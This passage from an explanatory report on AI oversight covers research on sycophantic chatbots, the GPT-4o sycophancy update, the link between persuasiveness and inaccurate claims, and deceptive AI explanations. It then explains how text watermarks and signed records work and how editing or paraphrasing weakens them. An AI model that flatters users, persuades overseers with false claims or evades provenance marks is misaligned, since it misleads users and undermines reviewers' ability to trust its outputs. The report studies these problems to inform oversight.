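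Participants rated how right they had been and how good the answer was, on scales from 1 to 7. The score for willingness to repair the conflict combined three items on whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows how much the approving answer changed each rating compared with the disapproving one.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
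|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The approving answer therefore made people less willing to repair the conflict, and they rated it higher and were more inclined to come back. Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author changed its effect on their judgement of the conflict. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Nobody had established who was at fault there, so a participant who became less willing to apologise was not necessarily making a mistake.

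A bigger limitation is that there was no neutral answer to compare with, so some of the difference could come from the disapproving chatbot making people more self-critical. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one. Blaming the other person is a different measure from feeling in the right, but this result makes the size of the harm less certain.

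The same researchers found that people discussing a personal problem rated the sycophantic AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but no higher for information. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A single overall rating combines all of these reasons.

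People seem to like agreement only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices about things like investing and sharing money, with either no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the results of Cheng and colleagues, because their participants received either approval or condemnation, whereas both chatbots in this study already leaned towards the user.

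The ordinary chatbot gave users more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together than they did without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users largely allow for the slant and still learn from the content. This is good evidence that sycophantic advice can be useful, at least for decisions that involve people's self-image less than a quarrel with a friend does.

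### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

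Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to two versions. They seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the version because it gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' vague unease.

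By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The A/B test may have accurately measured what users liked, but the mistake was to treat that as evidence that the model was behaving well. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

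### How newer models score

How sycophantic a newer model looks can depend heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four recent models with simple probes, such as objecting to a correct answer, and 22 of its 24 results showed 0% sycophancy. But when one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered open-ended personal questions, it validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for people. That trial had only ten prompts, but it suggests that a model can pass the simple tests and still be much more approving than people.

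Longer conversations also expose more failures. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press each model over five messages. In one conversation, a user anxious about a performance review kept pushing the model to justify manipulating test data. Across 390 scenarios, the failure rate ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 and 27% for GPT-6 Astra to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 94% of the failures, the faulty reply came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. The researchers selected difficult scenarios, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

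Sycophancy shows little sign of declining steadily. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models and found that all of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

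### Why one answer is not enough

One user asked whether they were wrong for pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years. A model replied that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship beyond money. Stanford's account cites this as an example of approval in neutral, academic language. A thoughtful friend might conceivably say the same. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study called the approving and disapproving chatbots objective about equally often.

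The fault becomes visible over many answers. If people approve of 39% of the conduct they are asked about and a model approves of 87%, then 20 questions should produce about 8 approvals from people and 17 from the model. An overseer can see that the model approves too often even without knowing which of its 17 approvals are wrong.

Another method needs no human baseline. The tester changes only who is asking and checks whether the verdict changes, much as Sharma and colleagues changed who had written a text. *Narration-of-Thought* applied this to moral conflicts, using pairs of prompts that told the same story from opposite sides. In a small trial, three models found the narrator not at fault in both versions of 60–80% of the pairs, even with a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning. A person who saw only one of the two verdicts might have thought it fair.

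An origin detector can't measure flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' study of imagined conflicts, GPT-4o wrote both the approving and the disapproving replies, so a perfect detector would have flagged them all as AI-written.

### When agreement is deserved

Agreement is often right, and a kind answer can be better than a cold one. A test that counts all validation as sycophancy will penalise models for agreeing with users who are right or acknowledging that users are upset. Meng raises a related concern that reducing sycophancy could make AI seem less empathetic and less useful.

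Pulipaka and colleagues therefore scored warmth separately. A model fails on sycophancy if it gives in without good reason, and on warmth if it ignores or distorts what the user has shared. They tested this with three sets of standing instructions:

| Model | Failure | Ordinary instructions | Put accuracy first | Accuracy with warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
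| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Warmth | 5.5% | 41.8% | under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Warmth | 0.9% | 15.5% | under 1% |

Telling the models to put accuracy first nearly eliminated sycophancy but made their answers colder. A developer who tracked only sycophancy would have missed the second effect. Asking for both accuracy and warmth avoided the coldness and kept most of the reduction in sycophancy. However, the researchers had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

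## Do the most persuasive AI arguments stay accurate?

A persuasive answer changes what the user thinks, whereas a sycophantic one agrees with it. Changing the user's mind is good if the user was wrong, but bad if it leads an overseer to accept a mistake. In the largest experiments so far, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate, though false claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones.

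### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for it, and then rate it again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something neutral. Researchers need this group because ratings change even without persuasion, especially among people chosen for their extreme opinions. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups, in points on the scale. Some researchers ask again months later to see how much of the effect has lasted.

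This procedure does not measure whether the argument was sound. A shift from 40 to 60 counts the same whether a real statistic or an invented one caused it. To measure accuracy, researchers have to check the claims separately or use questions with known answers.

### More claims, more persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 positions. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

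Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Ten times as much training compute went with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion, and tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4. Training and prompting could do more:

| Change to the persuader | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
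| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points (GPT-4o, March 2025) |
| Reward model for persuasion (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | No clear effect | +4.9 points |

The reward model in the third row learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score, without any instruction to prefer false claims.

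The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and prompts that relied on storytelling or moral appeals persuaded less than the prompt that asked for facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The number of false claims per conversation would rise from about one to seven, and the number of accurate claims from about five to 16.

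The researchers also tested whether false claims made the models more persuasive. They told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A comparison of all the conditions gives better evidence. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive. So inaccuracy looks like a by-product of pushing a model to make more claims. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also cautions against concluding that inaccurate claims are more persuasive.

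In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford finds these results encouraging because they suggest that models change minds as people do, with evidence and argument rather than psychological tricks. This describes the method fairly, but it is reassuring only if the audience can tell good evidence from bad.

### Faster than a champion debater

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports results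 in both directions and attributes much of the variation to context.

The models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the models had to write short messages at a human pace, their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and their lead over the debaters disappeared. By then, the debaters had also received coaching.

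Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' ratings of how strongly they felt their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Accuracy varied a lot between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a model can be more persuasive than people without being less accurate.

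The persuasive effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points after five to ten months. This fading matters a lot for elections, but it does little to protect an overseer who approves an output right after reading the argument for it.

### Arguing for the right answer and the wrong one

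Quiz answers, unlike political opinions, can be marked right or wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, that was randomly assigned on each question to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that the persuader might be unhelpful, but the rules forbade them to look anything up.

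| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Both kinds of persuader raised that accuracy when they argued for the correct answer and lowered it when they argued for a wrong one. Claude had the larger effect in both directions, roughly doubling the odds that people chose whichever answer it argued for, whether that answer was right or wrong.

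Quiz takers agreed with Claude 82.4% of the time when it was right and 44.9% when it was wrong, so being convinced by Claude had an evidential weight of 1.8, in the sense used earlier for a rater's approval. For human persuaders the weight was 2.1. Agreement with Claude was slightly weaker evidence of a right answer than agreement with a human persuader, even though Claude was more convincing. Because Claude argued for the right answer about half the time, only about 65% of the answers that agreed with it were correct, which is worse than people did alone. About 76% of the answers that disagreed with it were correct.

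Quiz takers became more resistant to Claude's arguments for wrong answers, which succeeded about 1.6 percentage points less often with each question. Its success in arguing for right answers showed no clear decline. The sharpest change came after someone had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. From then on, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. In a follow-up test, DeepSeek V3 also lost influence over time when it argued for wrong answers.

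Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage came partly from words of extreme conviction, such as "completely" and "totally". That can't be a general explanation, because the models in *AI out-persuades expert humans* used fewer such words than their human rivals and were still more persuasive.

### Reasons for a false verdict

An AI's false verdict can influence people even without an argument. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an explanation adds to that influence. In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then called each headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half saw only the verdict, while the others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

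One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". A deceptive explanation called the headline true and described a national bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 points.

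Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. This doesn't mean that lies make better arguments, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

Participants were better at noticing bad logic than false facts. An explanation is logically invalid if its verdict wouldn't follow even if all its claims were true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones, but belief in true headlines didn't clearly differ. Scoring high on a test of reflective thinking didn't clearly protect people from being misled. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline that came with a deceptive explanation, so an overseer shouldn't choose reviewers by how well informed they say they are.

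The researchers had to decide what was true before labeling explanations deceptive, and they seem to have got at least one item wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), also tested trivia. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so a participant persuaded by that explanation would have been right. The 2025 version reports results only for headlines.

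### When facts correct a false belief

Persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to an AI substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect had hardly changed two months later. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two further experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A model summarised the belief in a statement for them to rate from 0 to 100, then argued against it. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

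| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so length or framing may have had smaller effects. The second experiment used a newer model and added a control group that chatted about something else. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 in the control group. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5%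 in the control group. A single tailored message, without any conversation, lowered belief by 11.8 points.

Halving the length of the replies removed about a third of the claims without weakening the effect. This partly conflicts with the finding that more claims persuade better, and Costello and colleagues suggest that the right evidence may matter more than the amount. The political experiments are larger and varied the number of claims much more, but they mostly asked models to defend a position rather than respond to a particular person's reasons.

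*Just the Facts* varied whether the model used facts, not whether the facts were true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. But it notes that earlier checks on the more beneficial kinds of persuasion found few falsehoods, so persuasive arguments can stay accurate. One possible reason is that there is plenty of evidence against a popular conspiracy theory, whereas a model that has to produce 25 claims for an assigned political position may run out of good ones.

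### From survey participants to reviewers

A common criticism of this research is that participants are paid to read long, dense arguments that they would avoid in ordinary life. Both teams led by Hackenburg accept that AI could be less persuasive to the public for this reason. The criticism applies less to oversight, because a reviewer is also paid to read the whole argument.

Reviewers may have more expertise than these participants, but the experiments provide little evidence about how much it would help. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the experts were the persuaders and the audience was ordinary survey participants. The models' advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). None of the experiments tested a model's argument on a specialist with time and access to sources.

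Time and sources should help reviewers a great deal. If 30% of a model's claims are false, a reviewer who checks five at random has an 83% chance of finding at least one false claim, and Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became warier after recognizing just one bad argument. Checking every claim is harder, because at three minutes each, the 37 claims from one of the 2026 conversations would take nearly two hours, while a typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes. If the conclusion depends on just one of the 37 claims, five random checks have only a 14% chance of including it.

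The loss of accuracy during training could also occur with expert reviewers if developers reward models for persuading them. The reward model for persuasion learned only from changes of opinion, so an unchecked false claim could receive as much reward as a true one. If reviewers checked claims before giving their verdict, false claims would reduce the model's reward, but hurried reviewers would recreate the problem that Wen and colleagues found.

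Even a thorough fact-check covers only the claims a model makes. The fact-checkers in the political experiments rated claims one at a time, so an argument could be rated accurate while omitting evidence that would have led the reader back to their original view.

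## What do watermarks and signed records prove?

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer deliberately puts into a model's word choices, whereas ordinary detectors look for patterns that the model acquired by accident. Readers can't see the watermark, but anyone with the secret key can test for it. A signed record is a note attached to a file that states which tool made or changed it. Both are evidence of provenance, and both need the cooperation of the company that runs the model.

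### A tournament between words

The best-documented text watermark is SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain how it works. The model computes its usual probabilities, and the watermark changes only how the software picks a token from them:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to get a seed. The seed looks random, but the same key and the same four tokens always produce the same one.
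2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament.
3. The software draws candidates from the model's probabilities, eight of them for a three-round tournament. A likely token may appear several times.
4. The candidates meet in random pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin flip settles ties.
5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

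The detector uses the text and the key, but doesn't need the language model. At each position it recalculates the seed and looks up the scores of the token that appears there, then averages the scores over all positions and rounds. Someone writing without the key can't favour high-scoring tokens, so ordinary text averages about 0.5. Marked text averages more because high-scoring tokens were more likely to be chosen.

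Most of the paper's experiments used 30 rounds. Each round adds evidence but leaves less choice for the next, so later rounds add less than earlier ones.

### One round by hand

Suppose the tournament has one round and the two candidates are different words. Their scores are equally likely to be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. The winner scores 1 in every case except the first, so a marked word scores 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for an unmarked word. Over 100 words, you would expect 75 ones instead of 50. The standard deviation for 100 coin flips is 5, so 75 is five standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 3.5 million tries.

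The two candidates are often the same word, though, and then its score is just a coin flip. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the general formula for one round:

$$P(\text{winner scores 1}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - C}{4}$$

C is the probability that two draws from the model give the same word, which is the sum of the words' squared probabilities. The table shows how much text the detector needs if C is the same for every word.

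| The model's options for the next word | C | Average score | Words needed for five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many, all equally likely | Near 0 | 0.75 | 100 |
| Two, at 50% each | 0.5 | 0.625 | 400 |
| Two, at 90% and 10% | 0.82 | 0.545 | About 3,100 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | No amount is enough |

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached the word "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so there is no choice of word for the watermark to influence.

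Watermarks and ordinary detectors do well on different models. RLHF can make a model more predictable, which tends to help ordinary detectors but weakens a watermark. A watermark would carry no signal on the model that always answers with the first of ten sentences.

### Does the mark change the text?

Top-k sampling makes text detectable by removing words that people would sometimes use. SynthID-Text instead uses random scores to choose between candidate words, without removing any. Averaged over those scores, two different candidates are equally likely to be chosen, so the chosen word has the same distribution as a single ordinary draw. The method is therefore designed so that detectability does not indicate quality.

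That guarantee depends on having two candidates per match. Suppose a match has three, two of them "grey" and one "overcast". "Overcast" should win a third of the time, but because both copies of "grey" share one score, "overcast" wins five times in twelve. Larger matches make the mark stronger but reduce quality somewhat, and Google uses matches of two in Gemini. Even with two, answers to the same prompt become somewhat more alike, which no reader of a single answer would notice.

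Google also tested the watermark on Gemini users by sending a random fraction of queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to one without it. It compared the feedback on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of how satisfied users were. It's much weaker evidence about correctness, because users may approve answers that are wrong or merely flattering, as the GPT-4o update showed. If the watermark had introduced a wrong drug dose into one answer in 10,000, the ratings would hardly have changed. Dathathri and colleagues also had raters compare marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions. The ratings showed no significant difference in correctness, but they too recorded people's impressions.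 Standard benchmarks are better evidence because they have known answers, and the watermark made no significant difference to those scores either.

### Tests by outsiders

Google ran that trial itself. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. For each of 500 questions, they generated one answer with the watermark, one without it from the same random seed, and one without it from a new seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers shows how much ordinary runs differ, a sensible baseline for judging the watermark's effect. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten programs per problem in each condition.

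| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the perplexity of prose with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change with a new seed and no watermark | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Correct programs without the watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Correct programs with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Marked prose caught at 400 tokens, with 1% false alarms | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC for prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC for code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

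The watermark changed prose no more than a new seed did, and a model used as a judge showed almost no preference between marked and unmarked answers. The 3.1-point loss on Llama's code is too large to attribute to sampling chance. This may be because the watermark preserves the model's probabilities only on average across keys, so the model can do slightly worse with a particular key on a particular set of problems.

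In these results, the detector could hardly recognise watermarked code. This was a bigger problem than broken code, which programmers had worried the watermark would cause. The model has so little choice when writing code that 25–31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

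Even on prose, these catch rates are well below the 97% that Pangram reached without a key. But the tests used different texts and models, and Nemecek and colleagues used a plain average rather than the trained detector that Google's software also offers, so a company's own system may do better. A higher catch rate is not the main reason to use a watermark, though.

The main advantage of a watermark is that false alarms don't depend on how a person writes. A student who writes like a model is no more likely than anyone else to match the secret key by chance, and a false alarm on one essay barely changes the chance of another on the next. The protection is incomplete, however. Dathathri and colleagues warn of spoofing attacks, which put a company's watermark on text that its model did not write.

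### The law and Claude's watermark

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated, as far as this is technically feasible. Standard editing help that doesn't substantially alter the user's text is exempt. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

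The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the law. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that signatories must generally mark content in at least two ways, but that a watermark alone is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. They must watermark text longer than 200 tokens. This rule doesn't make detection reliable at that length. In the tests on open models, the detector caught only 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens.

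About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission counted 266 by 18 November. Only 103 had signed the section for providers, but they include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate, worldwide, using a version of SynthID-Text. Users can't turn it off. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and within a week a tool advertised as removing the watermark had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

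In August, Anthropic said it would "soon" offer a detection service, but by early December the service had opened only as a private preview. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the preview is open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some companies that must check their own output. Anyone else can register interest. According to the same page, Anthropic has extended the watermark to many older models, though for six of them it may be unreliable when a developer changes the sampling settings.

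The code allows this kind of restricted access. Delbianco and colleagues explain that a company may limit who uses its text detector while the results could mislead people, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can still use it. OpenAI also requires people to apply for access. OpenAI's text watermark applies only in the EU or to users who opt in, according to a revised version of *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025).

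### Signed file records

Images and some other files can carry more exact evidence. When Claude makes a PNG or JPEG file, for example, Anthropic attaches a content credential, which is signed metadata that identifies the file as made or processed by Claude. The credential follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo editors also use to record where an image came from.

The company computes a short fingerprint of the file, then signs the fingerprint and the note with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the note is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since. The timestamps in an ordinary document have no such protection, so an investigator like the one the Caine Prize hired has to judge whether they are genuine.

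A credential has no threshold and needs no minimum length. It is also public, and Anthropic offers a free checker for its own credentials. But taking a screenshot, converting the format or sometimes saving the file again removes it. A watermark in a text, by contrast, survives copying and pasting.

If an image has lost its credential, a fact-checker must look for a watermark instead, and each company uses its own watermark. IPTC, a standards body for news media, notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to every provider's checker in turn. The code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for instance through a shared service.

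A valid credential shows that the holder of the private key signed this note about this file. It doesn't show that anything in the file is true. If Claude draws a chart from invented figures, the chart can still carry a valid credential.

### What a positive result means

A detected watermark is evidence that the model chose many of the words at some point, but the person who submitted the text may still have supplied all the ideas. When Claude translates someone's essay, it chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned press officers that a release they had written themselves could carry an AI signature after Claude tidied it up.

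How likely that is depends on how much Claude changes. If it corrects only the grammar and punctuation, most of the words are still the writer's, and the corrections may be too few to detect. As Anthropic acknowledges, the test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Ordinary detectors have the same difficulty with edited writing, and a secret key does not solve it.

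A watermark detector can also raise false alarms, and as with any detector, the share of its flags that are right depends on the base rate. If one text in a hundred came from the marked model, only about 37% of flags would be right at the Gemma test's catch rate of 59% and false-alarm rate of 1%. A stricter threshold would raise that share.

### What a negative result means

A text without a detectable mark may come from a person, another company's model, an open model running on someone's own computer, or the marked model itself, if the passage was too short or too predictable for the mark to be detected.

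A negative result from a watermark detector is weak evidence that the watermarked model didn't write a passage. If you think there is a 50% chance that Gemma wrote a 400-token passage with the watermark on, a negative result lowers that chance only to 29%. The result is even weaker evidence that no other AI wrote the passage.

Editing weakens the mark faster than you might expect. Each token's score depends on the token itself and the four before it, so replacing one word can spoil five scores. Delbianco and colleagues show that if an editor replaces each token with probability δ, the share of the signal that survives is

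$$(1-\delta)^{5}$$

Replacing 10% of tokens at random leaves 59% of the watermark signal, and replacing 20% leaves 33%. Because the detector can't separate spoiled scores from intact ones, the amount of text it needs grows with the inverse square of the share of signal left. It would need nearly three times as much text after 10% replacement and more than nine times as much after 20%.

A full paraphrase makes a text watermark even harder to detect. In a very small test for *Watermarking Without Standards*, the SynthID-Text detector found the mark in four of five original texts and in none of the ten paraphrases and summaries of them. The same researchers found that image and video watermarks survived 19 of 20 routine changes, such as compression, so not all watermarks are this fragile.

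Because so many results are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, Delbianco and colleagues propose that detectors report "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". Google's public software already has an "uncertain" category. An overseer who can only choose between "AI" and "human" will treat a missing watermark as stronger evidence of human authorship than it is.

### Where the mark cannot help

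Neither a watermark nor a signed record shows whether the text is right. A watermark is easier to detect where several words would do equally well than where only one is correct. If a watermarked model wrote a leaflet on drug doses, most of the evidence for the watermark would come from the sentences around the dose, such as whether they tell patients to "take" or "use" the medicine.

If the model assigns substantial probability to both 5 mg and 50 mg as the dose, the tournament may well determine which one appears in the output. On average over keys, it will select the wrong dose exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. The detector's score doesn't show which dose was selected, because each is equally likely to have the higher score.

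### Claims that outsiders cannot check

The dispute over Claude's watermark produced confident claims on both sides. Some users said that it was easy to remove, while others said that nobody could escape it. Anthropic said that it had no practical effect on quality and could not identify anyone. Nemecek and colleagues sort these claims by what it would take to settle them:

| Claim | What would settle it | Evidence so far |
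|---|---|---|
| The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Anyone can inspect the output | Consistent with the claim |
| It doesn't reduce quality | Outputs from Claude with and without the watermark | Tests on other models mostly support the claim |
| It survives light editing but not a full rewrite | Editing tests on Anthropic's own detector | Tests on other models support the claim |
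| It can't be traced to a user | An independent audit of the keys | Nobody outside the company can tell |

The last claim is the hardest to check. The published method stores no message about the user. But a company could give each customer a different key and later identify the customer by finding which key matches a text. An outsider could not detect this by testing the output.

A company also has good reason to switch the watermark off for very predictable text such as code, and no company discloses whether it does or for how much of its output. A detector might therefore find no watermark in an AI-written program because none was added.

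Nemecek and colleagues argue that this lack of verification is the main failure of governance, more serious than any flaw in watermarking itself. They say that people who can't test a company's assurances will assume the worst, which would explain why the complaints contradicted each other. Companies can produce matched outputs by changing little more than a setting, so Nemecek and colleagues think the companies chose not to provide the evidence. They want companies to release those outputs and detectors that report scores, and to disclose their settings. They also call for independent audits, an agreed test protocol and a common way to query every company's detector.

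The argument is weakest on quality. Anthropic has not released matched outputs, but the method's design, Google's trial and these researchers' own tests all suggest that any loss of quality is small. *Watermarking Without Standards* also acknowledges that some secrecy is legitimate, because anyone with free access to a detector can keep editing a text until the mark disappears or a forged one passes. Anthropic's private preview, which includes independent researchers, could answer some questions about editing and errors without creating that risk, but it would not settle how the company assigns its keys.

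The argument is strongest where a result could harm someone. An overseer can't work out how many flags are right without the false-alarm rate, and when Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September, no company had published one for its deployed detector. If the detector wrongly links someone to Claude, that person would have to contest the result using the detector company's own tool. Watermarks don't yet have an equivalent to the better arrangement in cryptography, where accredited private laboratories test security products against a published standard and NIST, the American standards agency, validates the results.

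## Do AI labels improve people's judgement?

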